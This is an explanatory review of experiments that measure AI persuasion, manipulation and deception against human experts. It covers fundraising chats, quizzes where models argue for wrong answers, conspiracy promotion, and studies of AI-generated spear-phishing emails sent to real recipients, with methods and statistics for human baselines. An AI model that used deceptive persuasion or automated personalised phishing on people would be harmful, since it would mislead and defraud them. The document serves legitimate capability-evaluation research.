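# Measuring AI persuasion and deception against human experts in social-engineering experiments

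## Persuasion, manipulation, deception and the human baseline

Research on AI persuasion studies how far AI systems can change what people believe or do by communicating with them. It usually focuses on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can write a phishing email, argue for a policy, ask for a donation or befriend a stranger by text. To find out how well models perform such tasks, researchers have a model and skilled people try the same task on real participants.

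*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers hired from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm that had collected money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. Participants from an online panel chatted by text with a canvasser or the model, without being told which, for a median of ten minutes. Each then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the model gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser, and the share who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher.

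In experiments like this one, a person or AI system (the persuader) tries to change what another person (the target) believes or does. The canvassers' result is a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same task, under stated conditions, with which one compares a model. The experiment measured skill at asking for money for a real charity. How relevant that skill is to fraud depends on how one defines persuasion and deception.

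### The terms

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) note in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that some writers count force and threats as persuasion, while others keep the word for reasoned argument. Their own scheme falls between these two uses. An overlapping team at Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), later restated it for use in experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

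In that scheme, persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the target's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Persuasion without manipulation is rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the target to weigh them. Coercion does not count as persuasion because it restricts the target's options by force.

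A fundraiser who truthfully tells her target what a pound will buy persuades him rationally. If she makes him feel so guilty that he gives to relieve the guilt, she manipulates him, though he may believe nothing false. If she invents a donor who will double every gift, she deceives him.

Social engineering, a term from computer security, spans these nested categories because it is defined by the persuader's goal. It means getting people to give access, information or money by influencing them rather than attacking their machines. The standard example is a phishing email, which poses as a message from a bank or an employer to obtain a password. Social engineers usually deceive, but the term does not require it. A caller who wears a receptionist down until she reads out a code is also doing social engineering.

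These categories are harder to separate in practice than in theory, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body in the same conversation. The word "deliberately" is also hard to apply when the persuader is a model, because researchers have no agreed way to establish what a model intends. Experimenters can largely avoid this problem by setting the goal themselves. They instruct the persuader to argue for an answer they know is wrong, then count how many targets end up believing it.

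*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) draws the lines differently, sorting notions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. For experiments, the choice of definition matters most on the harm axis. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. No ethics board would let researchers inflict such harm on participants, so an experiment cannot test the legal definition directly. Akbulut and colleagues treat an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, whether or not it succeeds, and separately measure small stand-ins for harmful outcomes.

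### Why honest persuasion is evidence about deception, and how far

In much of the published work, nobody instructs the persuader to be dishonest. This work still bears on deception because targets seem to respond to features that true and false messages share. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the target's sense that the partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed models to argue for or against conspiracy theories and found that the truthful side had no consistent advantage in changing beliefs. Misleading people did not always require false statements. A model that selects suggestive facts and leaves out their context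 can produce a false belief from true sentences, which is still deception under the definition above.

However, a test of honest persuasion does not show how well a model can deceive. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz for money while a persuader chatted with them. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, whom the researchers paid for success. For each question, only the persuader could see a tag indicating whether to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Claude's lead over the human persuaders was 3.5 percentage points when both argued for right answers and 10.3 points when both argued for wrong ones.

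An experiment in which persuaders argued only for right answers would have understated Claude's lead over humans. It would also have overstated how often Claude succeeds, since targets went along with it 88.6% of the time on right answers and 45.7% on wrong ones. The lead may have been smaller on right answers partly because human persuaders already succeeded 85.1% of the time, which left Claude little room to do better. Real fraud differs from both quizzes and policy arguments because a fraudster may also have to maintain a false identity and pass a check.

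### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Efficacy is how much a persuader changes targets' beliefs or actions. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of its own experiments, describes efficacy as whether the AI changes minds and propensity as how often it tries manipulative tactics.

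A model can use manipulative tactics more often without having more effect on its targets. When Akbulut and colleagues told a model to use such tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when it had only a goal to pursue. What targets believed or did often showed no matching difference. Counting tactics in transcripts therefore can't replace measuring changes in targets' beliefs and behavior.

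AI evaluation generally draws the same distinction. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) add that the two need different mathematical models. In standard test theory, the chance of success on a task only rises with ability. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so success is most likely within a band and less likely on either side. They suggest that a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate will succeed less often at persuasion. Their model also implies that too strong a tendency can reduce success, and a target who notices the pressure may well resist.

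Ability and willingness also need to be separated. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". An efficacy experiment records what happened to the target, including in conversations where the model did not try. Costello and colleagues told four models to argue for conspiracy theories. Three complied in 88–97% of conversations, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complied in 21.4% and mostly argued against the conspiracies, so belief in them fell. Its poor score shows that it was unwilling under those instructions, but doesn't show how persuasive it would have been if it had complied.

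With p as the share of conversations in which the model tries, the relation is

average effect = p × (effect when it tries) + (1 − p) × (effect when it does not).

In another of their experiments, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to promote conspiracies using only accurate arguments. Belief rose by 4.55 points on a 0–100 scale, on average across all conversations. But in 14.8% of conversations the model did not advocate the conspiracy, and belief fell by 14.4 points. These figures imply that belief rose by roughly 7.8 points in the conversations where the model did advocate it.

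*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025) tests only whether a model is willing to attempt persuasion. One model plays the persuader, another plays the target, and an automated judge marks whether the persuader made an attempt, regardless of whether anyone would have believed it. Human persuaders can also fail to try. Bored volunteers make a poor baseline, which is one reason researchers pay persuaders for results.

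### Three reference points

A model's result means little without a comparison. Researchers use three comparisons. Hackenburg and colleagues made all three in one set of experiments on British policy issues, in which targets rated their agreement from 0 to 100.

Comparing a model with no persuader shows whether it has any effect. Relative to a control condition in which targets had a neutral chat about a non-political topic, the models moved agreement by about 12.9 points. Comparison with ordinary people shows whether the model does better than an untrained person, and its lead over randomly chosen online workers was 8.2 points. Comparison with experts shows whether it exceeds skill that is scarce and expensive to hire, and its lead over elite competitive debaters was 4.6 points. Quoting any one of these figures as "how persuasive the AI is" can confuse readers, because each uses a different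 baseline.

Some experiments also use stricter controls than others. In the quiz experiment, the control group worked alone. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group static information cards that already favoured one side, so their comparison measures only what conversation with the model adds to reading a one-sided case. A model could score low on that measure because the cards were persuasive.

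To interpret the human comparisons, a reader needs to know who the humans were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls on evaluators to report how many people were in the baseline, how they were recruited and the conditions under which they worked. None of the three reference points accounts for cost, though a model that only equals an average person could still matter a great deal to someone who wants to run ten thousand conversations at once.

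### The arithmetic

The quantity of interest in a comparison with humans is

(model outcome − control outcome) − (human outcome − control outcome).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people talk to a model, 1,000 to an expert and 1,000 to nobody, and that 22%, 16% and 10% of them, respectively, then donate. The model's effect is 22 − 10 = 12 percentage points and the expert's is 16 − 10 = 6, so the model leads by 6 points. Researchers could calculate that lead without the control group, as 22 − 16, but they need the control group to see that the model persuaded twice as many people who would not otherwise have donated, a larger relative difference than 22% against 16% suggests.

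The control group's donation rate also does not cancel out when the two results come from different experiments. If the expert's 16% came from an earlier study in which 5% of the control group donated, the expert's effect would be 11 points and the model's lead would shrink from 6 points to 1. Liu and colleagues faced a similar problem in their second experiment, which had no human persuaders. They compared the model DeepSeek v3 with the humans from their first experiment, using only the question types that appeared in both experiments.

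In random assignment, chance decides which persuader, if any, each target meets, so the groups initially differ only by luck. Liu and colleagues' first experiment randomly assigned targets to model or human persuaders, but the borrowed comparison had no random assignment between the two.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. For the hypothetical 6-point lead, the interval is about 2.6 to 9.4 points.

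In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, the model raised donations over the control by 21.3 points of the £1 bonus and the canvassers raised them by 6.6, a difference of 14.7 (interval 11.3 to 18.1). Their summary also gives the result as a ratio, describing the model as "more than 3x" as effective. The ratio deserves less confidence than the difference because it divides by the canvassers' effect, which has an interval of 1.5 to 11.6. That interval is wide partly because the control group had only 341 people.

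Preregistration means researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, which makes it harder to pick the best-looking analysis afterwards.

Some studies report odds ratios instead of differences. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so 1 means no difference. In the invented example, the model's odds are 22/78 and the control's are 10/90, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.5, although only 2.2 times as many people donated. The gap between these two figures widens as the event becomes more common. Akbulut and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, so their figures are not directly comparable with a lead in percentage points.

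## How to design a human baseline

A human baseline score depends on the experimenter's choices, and some researchers do not report one for that reason. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of how well AI agents build financial spreadsheets, gives no human pass rate. It argues that the rate would depend on how experienced the human financial modellers were, how much time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work before grading, and that none of these has a standard setting. The benchmark instead defines a pass by what the work requires.

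Persuasion research mostly lacks an independent standard for good performance. A grader can check a spreadsheet against a correct one, but nobody has a comparable standard for how many strangers a good fundraiser should win over. The practical course is to fit the baseline's design to the claim and state the design choices openly, but evaluators have often done neither. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues, who found small convenience samples, different test items for humans and models, and results with no measure of uncertainty.

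### Whom to call an expert

Human baselines in AI research often consist of people who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students or collaborators. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) mention an image classifier that supposedly exceeded human performance, based on a comparison with one annotator. They advise researchers to decide whether their claim concerns novices, experts or both, and to exclude members of the research team from the sample.

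*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a baseline drawn from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits a claim about people in general, but a claim that a model outperforms people with a scarce, expensive skill requires a baseline of people who have that skill. Experimenters can look for them by track record, by profession or by holding a tournament. Hackenburg and colleagues used all three methods, recruiting debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, professional canvassers, and the winners of a contest among online workers.

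A debating title shows that someone can persuade judges under the rules of debating, which is not quite the same as persuading a stranger by text. Years of canvassing show experience, but perhaps mostly of talking to people in person. A tournament tests the right task but requires many more participants. One study had 1,154 workers hold 9,475 conversations to select 87 of them for the main experiment. Those 87 moved targets' agreement by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen workers. They had also practised for three hours, earned twice the hourly pay and competed for a £1,000 prize, so the difference can't all be attributed to selection.

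Tournaments also reward luck. Suppose that persuaders' true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, and that each persuader's results vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 25 points. After 13 conversations each, skill would account for only about 16% of the variation in persuaders' average scores (9 ÷ (9 + 625/13)). If someone scored 10 points above average, the best estimate would be that their true effect is about 1.6 points above average.

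Using the best human result as the baseline is risky for the same reason. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI systems' judgement in planning research, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the better attempt as the standard. This sets a demanding human standard and may work well where one attempt is a good guide to skill, but in persuasion it can badly overstate human skill. If 18 equally skilled persuaders each talked to 57 targets, with the same spread of 25 points, luck alone would put the top scorer about 6 points above the average.

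### Pay and preparation

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to describe how they got human participants to do their best. Pay attracts skilled people and gives them a reason to try. Hackenburg and colleagues paid random online workers £12 an hour, with £10 extra for the top tenth. Debaters earned £30 an hour and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They also received a bonus for each conversation, calculated as £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, which came to about £8.50 on average. Canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes, but received no bonus for each conversation.

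Preparation differed too. The debaters had 21 days' notice, spent about eight paid hours on research, voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for and held about five practice conversations. The canvassers had seven days' notice, no paid preparation and no practice on the platform. They had the most professional experience but the least chance to get used to the medium, so their results may understate what they could do after a week of typed conversations. The AI can still be compared with a particular group as the researchers prepared it, but a gap between two human groups reflects differences in pay and practice as well as skill.

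Other studies could copy how *TasteVal* prepared its experts. It paid each expert to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review. During that time, the experts saw only a high-level summary of the problem, so they could refresh their knowledge without starting the task early.

In deception experiments, paying human experts a bonus for each success may reward tactics that a charity or employer would punish. If so, the baseline describes what people do when nobody holds them to account, which could be appropriate for studying fraud but not fundraising.

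### Equal or natural conditions

Cowley and colleagues want researchers to give humans and algorithms matching trials and to avoid tasks that unfairly favour either side. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* asks for both to have the same instructions, response format and tools. In a conversation, strictly equal conditions would mean limiting the model to a human's typing speed and message length. Whether that is desirable depends on the research question.

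Natural conditions, where each side works in its usual way, suit a charity deciding whether to replace its canvassers. They also suit a bank worried about fraud, because a fraudster would not slow a model down to make the comparison fair. Equal conditions help explain why the model wins. If its lead disappears when it has to write short messages slowly, speed and length probably explain much of that lead. Hackenburg and colleagues ran both versions, including an AI that they held to the debaters' pace and length. Models follow length limits only loosely, so an experimenter who wants messages of equal length has to measure them and adjust the limit as the data come in.

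Experimenters should control for information as carefully as they control for speed. If the model receives a profile of the target and the human canvasser does not, part of the model's lead comes from the profile.

A human baseline also depends on whether the human may use AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build AI agents, let its two human participants use an AI coding assistant. *TasteVal* gave its experts the same coding model as the AI systems but forbade AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of their conversations. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many capability thresholds in policy documents refer to expert-level work without specifying whether the expert has AI assistance.

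A rule that applies to everyone can still hamper only one side. The ban on pasting didn't affect the AI, but it stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers, as a canvasser at work might well do. They also couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that these restrictions may have slowed people down.

### Drawing targets and keeping them blind

Experimenters often recruit targets through an online panel such as Prolific, whose members take part in studies for pay. The results may not apply to people who would be unwilling to chat with a stranger for money.

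Software should randomly assign each target to a human or AI persuader on arrival. This is difficult because a model is always available, while a human persuader may be busy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, targets assigned to a human waited longer and were less likely to get a conversation. If impatient people leave, the human persuaders end up with unusually patient targets. The researchers checked for this and report that it affected neither the make-up of the groups they analysed nor the AI's lead.

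Other targets leave after the conversation has begun, as between 3.5% and 5.0% did in each experiment. In two of the four experiments, the rate differed between conditions. The researchers accounted for this with Lee bounds. They removed either the highest or the lowest outcomes from the group that lost fewer people until both groups had the same completion rate, then recalculated the difference. The AI's lead stayed above zero even in the less favourable calculation.

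In a single-blind experiment, such as Hackenburg and colleagues', the targets don't know which condition they are in. The researchers avoided asking targets to guess, because most had several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones, so they asked how human-like the partner seemed. Blinding conflicts with natural conditions, because an instant reply of several hundred words may reveal that the partner is a model, while slowing the model's replies changes what the experiment measures.

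*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers report blinding separately for participants, administrators, outcome assessors and analysts. Its guidance is for trials that give some people access to AI and withhold it from others, so it applies to persuasion experiments only by analogy. Human canvassers will always know they are in the human group, but the people who code the transcripts or analyze the data can be blinded to which group is which, and this takes little effort.

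### Which outcome to fix in advance

Researchers who preregister have to name one primary outcome, because testing several makes a false positive more likely. A donation experiment could measure how many people gave anything, the average gift, or how much targets say they like the charity. With ten independent outcomes and no real effect on any of them, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers also have to specify when they will measure the primary outcome, since effects fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, the primary outcome was the share of a £1 bonus that targets gave away.

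If the concern is what targets do, an action is a better primary outcome than an attitude. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated. Asking targets whether they would trust a caller is therefore a doubtful substitute for observing whether they hand over a code.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a study of how AI affects volunteers' laboratory work, argues that such research should aim for a rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour rather than emphasise a single test. The researchers noticed that the AI invented details about the laboratory's equipment and badly confused the volunteers, which a final score alone would not have revealed. Transcripts can provide similar detail in persuasion research, so experimenters should keep and read them. But description alone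 cannot establish that a model raises more money than a canvasser, and it is hard to support that claim without an outcome fixed in advance.

### How hard to try with the model

A poor prompt or a refusal can lower a model's score, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the methods evaluators used to draw out the model's performance. A checklist from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, covers pilot studies, prompt design and the software that lets a model act as an agent.

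Prompting the model well is the counterpart of paying and preparing the experts. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* uses the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, what a test records, and competence, the underlying ability. A canvasser who types slowly and a model with a clumsy prompt may both perform below their competence. A study that corrects this for only one side will bias the comparison, and readers can't detect the bias unless the study reports what it did for each.

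Researchers who test twenty prompts and report the best score can unintentionally inflate the result, because the best score partly reflects luck, as it does in a tournament. They should choose the prompt on one set of targets and measure its effect on another. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar by using the persuasion strategies that had worked best in earlier experiments.

How much effort a study needs depends on its claim. Ordinary settings suit a study of what typical users encounter, but a developer who wants to rule out a danger should try about as hard as a determined criminal would.

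### How many targets

Suppose a model and an expert each try to persuade 25 targets, and about half of each group complies. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from one repetition of the experiment to the next, is

√(0.5 × 0.5/25 + 0.5 × 0.5/25) ≈ 0.141.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 28 percentage points, either way, so even an observed lead of 25 points would be compatible with no difference.

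Power is the chance that an experiment will detect a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of targets in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and d is the gap between them. Detecting 55% against 45% takes about 390 targets per group. Because d enters as a square, a gap half that size needs about four times as many, or roughly 1,570.

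*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005 for novel claims, with some relaxation for preregistered samples above 1,000 per group. This changes 1.96 to 2.81 in the sample-size formula and raises the required sample from 390 to about 660.

Measuring agreement before the conversation as well as after can greatly reduce the number of targets a study needs, and therefore its cost. If agreement is scored from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, a study needs 390 targets per group to detect a 5-point difference. If scores before and after the conversation correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier score removes 64% of the variance, and the study needs only about 140 per group. Studies that measure click-through rates usually can't make this adjustment, because recipients have no comparable earlier score.

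### Why experts must be sampled too

Those formulas treat targets as the only source of chance. Experts are one as well, since a different set of canvassers would have raised a different amount. With J experts who each meet m targets, the variance of the human average is

τ²/J + σ²/(Jm),

where τ is the standard deviation of the experts' true effects and σ is the standard deviation of outcomes among one expert's targets. More targets shrink only the second term. The first shrinks only if the researcher hires more experts.

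The table divides 1,026 targets among different numbers of experts, with σ = 25 points. That total is close to the number of canvasser conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment.

| Experts | Targets each | Standard error if τ = 3 | Standard error if τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,026 | 3.10 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 513 | 2.26 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 171 | 1.45 | 0.83 |
| 18 | 57 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
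| 54 | 19 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

For the τ = 3 column, suppose that a model, also with 1,026 targets, leads by 5 points. With 18 experts, the 95% interval on the lead runs from about 2.4 to 7.6. With one expert, it runs from about −1.3 to 11.3, so the experiment can't show that the model beats experts in general. An analyst who ignored the first term would report about 2.8 to 7.2 for the one-expert experiment and wouldn't notice the error, because data from a single expert contain no information about τ.

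The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which estimates both the average effect and the variation between persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues used one with a separate term for each persuader. In the political experiments, they also included a term for each target, because many targets had more than one conversation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, recommends related models for AI benchmarks, partly because they show how much of the uncertainty comes from each source.

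The 0.7 in the last column is Hackenburg and colleagues' pooled estimate from their political experiments. If it is right, persuaders of the same class differ little, and hiring more of them adds little precision. But each debater held only about 18 conversations, which is thin evidence about any one of them. The estimate also may not hold in other settings, since skill could vary far more among people who make fraudulent phone calls than among people who type arguments about policy.

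The formula also assumes that the experts are a random draw from the population the claim is about. Eighteen canvassers from one firm can at best represent canvassers like those at that firm. With very few experts, it may be better not to estimate an average. *AppSci-Bench*, for example, had two human participants and treated each attempt as a separate point of comparison.

### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

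If the model really has a 10-point lead, the experiment with 25 targets per group has only about an 11% chance of producing a statistically significant result. The experimenters would usually find "no significant difference", and a headline could then claim, without support from the data, that the model had matched human experts or was no better than they were.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the model and the experts differ by enough to matter, and the data must show otherwise. Before collecting data, the researcher sets a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the model is worse than the experts by more than the margin, and one to rule out that it is better by more than the margin. Both tests reject at the 5% level when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference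 lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

With a margin of 5 percentage points and success rates near 50%, an equivalence test needs about 1,710 targets per group for 80% power, even if the model and the experts perform equally well. Variation between experts raises that number. Small studies that claim parity have therefore usually just failed to find a difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of the slowed AI with coached debaters is more informative than most null results, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. If they had set an equivalence margin of 2 points beforehand, the result would have met it, but it would not have met a margin of 1 point.

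The margin must depend on how the result will be used. A 2-point difference may be trivial to a charity choosing between two fundraisers but serious when a model contacts a million people. Sometimes only one direction matters. To show that a model is worse than experts, a developer needs the entire interval for the difference (model minus human) to lie below zero; a wide interval that includes zero is not enough.

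### What to report

Wei and colleagues published a reporting checklist alongside their review. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for reporting the human group's performance statistics and any differences between the human test and the AI's. Evaluators without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of comparison. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard summaries of AI evaluations, also recommends piloting the test and calibrating the baselines before the main run.

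*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against *STREAM (ChemBio)* and found that they gave many of the details it calls for inconsistently and a few not at all. Official guidance does not always cover human baselines. For example, the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* excludes expert assessments and studies of human uplift (how much AI access improves people's performance).

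*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a sentence template for quickly checking a claim. The claim should include the population and task, the condition, the effect size with its interval, the comparison and the period, followed by where further generalisation needs more evidence. For the donation experiment, the claim should be limited to British online panel members, text chats with Claude Opus 4.6, immediate gifts from a £1 bonus and canvassers from a single firm. Larger sums, phone calls and other fundraisers would need their own experiments.

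## Phishing emails sent to real recipients

Researchers randomly assign people to receive a phishing email written by a human expert, by a model, or by a model with human help. Each email contains a harmless link unique to its recipient, which lets the researchers measure the click-through rate, the share of recipients who click. This design costs less than a live conversation because the expert can write in advance and nobody has to wait for a partner. However, it doesn't test how well the persuader answers questions, because the persuader sends only one message.

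Several recent experiments study spear phishing, in which the email uses details about the recipient. A spear phisher has to research each target before writing, which used to make the method slow and expensive. An experiment on spear phishing therefore tests the ability both to find useful facts about someone and to use them in a convincing message.

### The claim that AI matches experts

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people. A 2024 preprint of the same experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, claimed that the AI's emails "performed on par with human experts".

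The researchers recruited participants with flyers on and around university campuses and through university mailing lists, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work when they signed up. They knew they would receive targeted marketing emails, but learned only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing and that the researchers had tracked the links.

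A spreadsheet function divided the recipients at random into four groups. The control group received a lightly adapted spam email about a research workshop. The second group received an email written by human experts. For the third, GPT-4o compiled a profile of each person from public web pages, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to write an email. The same system produced the fourth group's emails, but two of the researchers checked them before they were sent. They edited the text of 48% of these emails, usually by a word or two, and corrected the background research for 8%.

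| Email | Recipients | Clicked | Click-through rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 26 | 3 | 11.5% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 | 54.2% | 35–72% |
| Automated AI | 26 | 14 | 53.8% | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | 25 | 14 | 56.0% | 37–73% |

(One passage in the journal version gives the two AI groups as 25 and 26 people, but only 26 and 25 fit the published rates.)

The automated emails did 0.3 percentage points worse than the experts' email, but because the groups were so small, the 95% interval runs from about 28 points worse to 27 points better. An equivalence test would have passed only with a margin of about 24 points, which is far too wide to conclude that the two performed equally well.

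Heiding and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 100 to 125 people in total, but they assumed a large effect. With about 25 people per group and rates near 50%, an experiment has 80% power only if the true gap is at least about 37 percentage points. The sample was adequate for comparing the AI's emails with the control group's spam. The AI's emails clearly worked much better, with a gap of 42 points (interval roughly 20 to 65). The preprint's claim that they did 350% better deserves less weight, because that figure is calculated by dividing by the control group's click rate, which is based on three clicks.

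### One email for all the experts

The researchers themselves served as the experts, but they do not state how many took part. They wrote a single email for the whole group, offering a research collaboration broad enough to suit almost any student or academic. The expert click-through rate therefore reflects only one email. If the true rates of different expert emails had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the interval around the difference between the AI and experts in general would widen from about ±28 percentage points to about ±34.

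Claude's emails were also more personalised. They drew on each recipient's projects and interests, whereas the experts' email used little more than the fact that everyone worked or studied at a university. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of who wrote the email from the effect of how much the writer knew about the recipients. Experts who had researched each recipient might have done better, though one broad email may also have suited such a uniform audience unusually well.

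A formatting mistake adds to the uncertainty. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link covered a long stretch of text instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The researchers say this difference may be due to chance, and with such small numbers it may well be. But if they had analysed only the correctly formatted emails, the experts' click rate would have been 38%, 15 percentage points below the AI's.

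The group's previous experiment had a clearer result. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) tested emails on 112 participants and reported each click rate as a range. The rate was 30–44% for GPT-4's emails and 69–79% for emails that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making phishing credible. It was 43–81% for emails that combined GPT-4 with the rules, and 19–28% for generic phishing emails. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* gives the first three rates as 37%, 74% and 62%, which are the midpoints of those ranges. If the four groups were of equal size, the human lead of 37 points has an interval of about 13 to 61 points, so the human writers were probably better.

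The 2024 preprint describes the change from one experiment to the next as a significant improvement in AI. Some improvement is likely, since the AI's advantage over the control email rose from about 14 points to 42. However, the rate for human-written emails fell from 74% to 54%, and it is unlikely that the experts had become worse at phishing. The second experiment used different lures and participants and gave the AI access to personal details, so the trend reflects these changes as well as progress in the models.

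### A university's whole staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), had 7,741 recipients, nearly everyone at TU Braunschweig in Germany whose staff address the researchers could find. The researchers ran the study as part of the university's regular phishing awareness training. A week before the first emails, staff were told that a phishing exercise was coming and that they should delete anything suspicious.

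The researchers searched the web for each address and found public information about 4,010 people. Models small enough to run on a single graphics card used this information to write personalised emails to 3,310 of them. Most of the other staff received either a generic password-reset message that people had written for earlier trainings or a generic survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

Czybik and colleagues report that 10.0% of people clicked on the personalised AI emails and 3.9% on the generic ones. They say this almost tripled the click rate, but their exact ratio, 2.74, matches the figures for all personalised emails, including 100 that a human wrote. For the AI emails alone, the ratio is about 2.6 when both rates are calculated from delivered emails.

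Even this comparison involves different kinds of people, because only staff with public information could receive a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to staff without any. The staff without public information could well have included more people who seldom read their email. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. Within this group, 10.4% clicked on a delivered AI-personalised email and 5.9% on a delivered generic one. Personalisation raised the click rate by 4.5 percentage points (interval 2.3 to 6.8), to about 1.8 times the generic rate rather than triple.

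The benefit also depended on how much the models had found. The researchers divided people into three groups by the length of their profiles:

| Public information | Personalised AI email | Generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.5% |

Each figure for generic emails combines the human-written and AI-written ones and is based on only about 180 people. Still, there is no clear sign that personalisation helped with the people about whom the most was known.

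Czybik and colleagues think that when the models were given a lot of text, they paraphrased it and used fewer of the concrete facts that make an email convincing. As evidence, they report that 70% of emails in the group with the most information had very little word overlap with the profile, compared with 62% and 65% in the other two groups. That seems a small difference to explain a halving of the click-through rate. People with long public profiles may instead receive many unsolicited invitations and have learned to ignore them. The results for the generic emails can't rule this out, because those emails were about password resets rather than invitations.

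### The human who personalised emails

A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote emails to 100 randomly chosen people with public information. The researcher had five minutes to read about each target and two minutes to write, and used the same invented senders as the AI. Of the 99 people whose email arrived, 24 (24.2%) clicked, compared with 10.4% for the AI's emails. The difference was 13.9 percentage points (interval 5.3 to 22.4).

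This is a better comparison than one using a single email written for a group, because both sides personalised their emails using public web pages. But the human baseline comes from one person, so the interval doesn't account for differences between experts.

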